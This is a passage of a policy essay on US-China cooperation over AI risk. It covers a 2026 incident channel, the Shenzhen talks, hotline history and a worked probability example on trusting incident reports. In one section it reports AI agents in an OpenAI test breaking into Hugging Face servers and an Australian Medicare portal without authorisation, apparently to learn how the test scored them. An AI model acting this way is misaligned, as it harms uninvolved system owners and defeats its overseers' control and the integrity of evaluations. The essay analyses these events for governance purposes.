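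Kreps is more convincing about the danger of uncertainty than about speed as the solution, because governments could reduce uncertainty directly. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the volume, propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example through separate hardware or watermarks that others can verify. In Jervis's terms, this would help observers tell offensive arms from defensive ones. The cartel's task would be hard to arrange because military and civilian AI are often identical today.

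### Safety without the threat of sabotage

Two of the three RAND critics of MAIM have since supported alternatives. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making AI development more resilient. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances.

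Building resilience to attack is nearly the reverse of MAIM's advice to stay vulnerable. Spare data centres and backup power let a country survive an attack without helping it launch one, so they should frighten others less than new weapons would. But they make it harder for rivals to stop a real bid for dominance. Resilience is most reassuring when outsiders can see what the protected computers are doing.

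Rendall and colleagues also suggest that one country's progress could make its rivals safer without any agreement. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which help prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Similarly, no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so a country that learns how to keep one under control has a selfish reason to share the method with its rivals.

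## The US-China channel for AI incidents

Rivals can make each other safer by explaining accidents before the other side mistakes them for attacks. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for this, after a summer in which AI agents broke into real computer systems without anyone ordering them to.

### Break-ins that nobody ordered

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that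 about 700 agents had taken part. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test scored them.

In June an OpenAI agent had also gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) described the breach in late September. Australia suffered the breach even though it had not built the agent and had no say in how OpenAI supervised it.

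If the portal had been Chinese, Beijing would have had to judge whether the United States was attacking it, because the agent came from an American company. The agent's purpose would have been as hard to determine as that of the intruders Buchanan describes. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote in November that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that such an incident was not a deliberate attack.

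Governments can warn each other of an accident only after the company responsible has noticed it and told them. If Chinese officials had called Washington on 17 July about a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, American officials could have honestly denied any part in it, because OpenAI did not yet know it was responsible. Three days later they would have had to correct themselves, and Beijing might not have believed the correction.

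### The September agreement

American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, without much success. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, explain that Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, so the talks drifted into politics and trade. The two governments also wanted different things from the talks. China treated them as part of stabilising the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The United States saw them as a specialised way to manage national security risks.

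MacCarthy and Schonander think Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 revived the idea of US-China talks. No Chinese institution received the model, and Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. In May, Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue between their governments. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security before Xi's visit to Washington in September.

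The White House published its account of the agreement late on 25 September, and China published its own the next day. The table draws on the American wording in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and the Chinese wording that ChinaTechNews.com quotes.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
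| **Purpose** | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| **Next exchange** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **Channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House said that both leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Trump prefers it because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording" but kept its own term. The difference hardly matters while Washington uses its term for AI in general, but it could if an American official later decided that an "SI incident" had to involve an unusually advanced system.

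Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks who will be at each end of the line, and whether a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash would count as an incident.

The channel's usefulness will depend on the answers. If officials report only threats to national security, they may leave out a break-in at a health insurance portal, which could be an early sign that a company has lost control of its agents. But if they report every malfunction, the other side may stop reading carefully. A definition limited to break-ins would also miss cases like the false report about a Chinese ship, in which a chatbot's mistake nearly led to an armed boarding.

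China's statement also said the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). That memorandum could be more useful than the AI channel in a confrontation at sea, because it would connect the people who can order ships and aircraft to stop.

### What the Shenzhen meeting added

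In early November, before the leaders met again, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". In September he had suggested discussing how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control and how to keep cyber and biological weapons capabilities from spreading to non-state groups, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

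Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day, however, he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". He did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls the announcement a new move for him.

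Bessent gave the most specific account, saying Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The public evidence for this agreement comes from the American side. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, describes China's official account of the AI talks as a single line about coordination, security risks and human control. She calls the military understanding "the lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation.

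TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. A commander who approved an attack would have been "involved" in launching it, even if software later chose every target without further approval.

Reports from Shenzhen do not mention a working incident channel or a definition of an incident, so the channel may still have been only a plan by early December. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that the new American limits on China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day the leaders met. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

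Chinese AI companies have changed more visibly. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 models released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, which found that developers had published safety reports for only 3.6 per cent of them, about 31. Since then, Tencent has published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that includes tests by outsiders. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its latest model. Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before publishing its parameters in stages.

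Thorbecke attributes the change to debates abroad and growing pressure within China. Chinese officials have announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use, and a government policy document in September added loss of control to its list of risks. The companies may have acted without any agreement between presidents, but their reports help other countries. A foreign government can at least check a published claim about a model against its own tests, especially when the model's parameters are public.

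### When to believe a message

The channel could ease the part of the security dilemma that comes from misread accidents. How much it helps depends on what information the two countries share through it.

In an example with invented figures, China finds American AI agents inside its power grid and puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 30 per cent. If the break-in was an accident, there is an 80 per cent chance that Washington will say so within a day. If it was deliberate, Washington might still claim it was an accident. The table shows what Beijing should believe the next day.

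| Chance that an attacker would send the same message | Chance of an attack if a message arrives | Chance of an attack if none arrives |
|---|---|---|
| **80%** | 30% | 30% |
| **40%** | 18% | 56% |
| **10%** | 5% | 66% |

A simple assurance from Washington would do little to convince China, because an attacker could give one just as easily. Washington would have to send something an attacker would be unwilling or unable to provide, such as records of what the agents did, a list of the systems they entered, and a way to shut them out. These would also help China repair the damage.

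As the last column shows, the more convincing the messages usually are, the more alarming it is when none arrives. In the bottom row, Beijing would put the chance of an attack at about two in three after a day of silence, even though one accident in five is also followed by silence. OpenAI took a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. A government that sets up such a channel therefore needs its companies to look for accidents and report them quickly, or the channel could make a misunderstanding worse.

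Companies and governments also have reasons to keep quiet about failures. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), by Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du, points out that reporting a failure can make everyone safer, while whoever reports it bears the burden and may reveal weaknesses to attackers. The safety that others gain is a positive externality, so companies and governments will tend to report too little.

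If reporting an accident lowers the sender's payoff by 3 and raises the receiver's by 5, two governments that each report one accident both gain 2. But either would gain 5 by hiding its own accident and receiving the other's report, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If accidents keep happening, each government can punish the other for hiding one by withholding its own next report, but only if it finds out about the hidden accident.

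A channel does much less to reduce the wish to lead, because learning that a rival's break-in was an accident does not make its next model less worrying. The day after he met Xi, Trump repeated his claim that whoever wins AI wins, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that a fair relationship meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage" (Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026)), which is hard to reconcile with an American policy of staying as far ahead as possible.

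A channel also doesn't let either country verify the other's commitments. A promise to keep humans in charge of major military operations would be as hard to check as the existing pledges on nuclear weapons.

### Earlier hotlines and the 2024 statement

Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". The hotline between Washington and Moscow was actually a teleprinter link, which the two governments agreed to set up in June 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to send, translate and deliver.

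The line proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the *Liberty*, in what Israel said was a mistake. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the scene to investigate, so that Soviet leaders would not think the United States was joining the war. Soviet ships were following the American fleet and could compare the message with what the aircraft did. A message about AI agents would be much harder for the other country to check.

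The US-Soviet hotline was meant to prevent a war caused by misunderstanding, so it was not a failure even though the rivalry continued and the Soviet nuclear arsenal kept growing until the 1980s. A modest US-China channel for AI incidents should be judged by the same standard.

A hotline also works only if somebody answers. After an American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. A government may refuse a call because it is angry or has not decided what to say. It may also think that some uncertainty is useful, since a rival that fears a misunderstanding has more reason to stay away. Regular calls about small incidents would help, because officials who already know each other are more likely to answer in a crisis.

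In a joint statement in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". As MacCarthy and Schonander explain, neither side's restraint depended on the other's. Each side already thought human control was wise, and the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

Such a statement is easy to keep because it commits both countries only to what they already wanted to do. For the same reason, it probably changed little about how either country commands its weapons. Its main value is that a later leader who wanted to give up human control would have to break a public promise.

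What Bessent described after Shenzhen follows the same pattern but covers many more decisions. A few people at the top of a government normally decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A major military operation involves thousands of decisions by people at every level, and the two governments have not said which of those decisions a human must make.

### Doubts in Washington and Beijing

Each side has suspected that talk of AI safety is a trick to help the other. Trump called fears that AI could threaten humanity a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. Chinese state media accused Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of "fearmongering" to preserve America's lead. Amodei gave both governments some grounds for suspicion by calling for cooperation with China while warning that it must not become the dominant AI power. A person can sincerely hold both positions, but a rival can easily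 hear only the second.

American sceptics can point to China's record on other promises. China is on course to buy the soybeans it promised for 2026 but has made only a fraction of the other farm purchases it promised. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, says China has learned to fulfil its promises step by step. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, thinks the summits achieved Beijing's aim of prolonging the talks. Delay can be a good tactic in a trade negotiation, but it would defeat the purpose of an incident channel, because a report that arrives a month late is almost useless.

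Chinese sceptics also have a reasonable complaint. Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, and Bessent's remarks support this reading. A Chinese official could ask why Beijing should help make American AI safer if Washington will use the time to get further ahead. The best answer is that an American accident could damage Chinese systems whichever country is leading.

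The governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. China's foreign ministry calls them an "important pathway" for the global governance of AI and wants the United Nations to have a central role. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". This dispute need not stop officials from reporting accidents to each other, but it makes adding other countries harder.

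### Cooperation without trust

Zhang and Du argue that the United States can benefit from cooperation on safety without trusting China, sharing its own frontier models or slowing down. Both countries want to contain AI-related cyber incidents before they spread through shared software and supply chains. MacCarthy and Schonander make a similar case for regular meetings between technical experts, who would compare ways of testing models and preventing failures. The agenda would exclude chip controls, China's open-weight models and Chinese access to American models.

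The idea of "parallel" action comes from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Each government hears what safety measures the other has adopted and copies the ones it finds useful, rather than adopting measures in exchange for concessions. A Chinese laboratory that learned an American method for stopping a runaway agent could test it on its own agents instead of taking anyone's word that it works.

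Others want more than a channel for incidents. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, would seek agreements that put some limits on Chinese AI development and modest limits on American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo suggests that the governments define red lines for cyber operations, biological risks and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander think both proposals go too far for now. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, also considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future.

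The modest approach is more realistic, but it still requires some trust. Experts can check a testing method for themselves, but the receiver of an incident report may have to decide within hours whether to believe it. Sharing methods also has risks, since a good test of whether a model can hack may teach someone how to make the model better at hacking.

The agreement also leaves out the countries most likely to be bystanders. Under the published texts, the United States would report an incident to China, but it would not have to tell Australia if an American agent entered another Australian portal. As an ally, Australia would probably hear anyway, but a country without such ties might have to wait for the company to announce it. The United States could send the same report to every country whose systems an American agent had entered, with little extra effort and without asking for China's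 consent.
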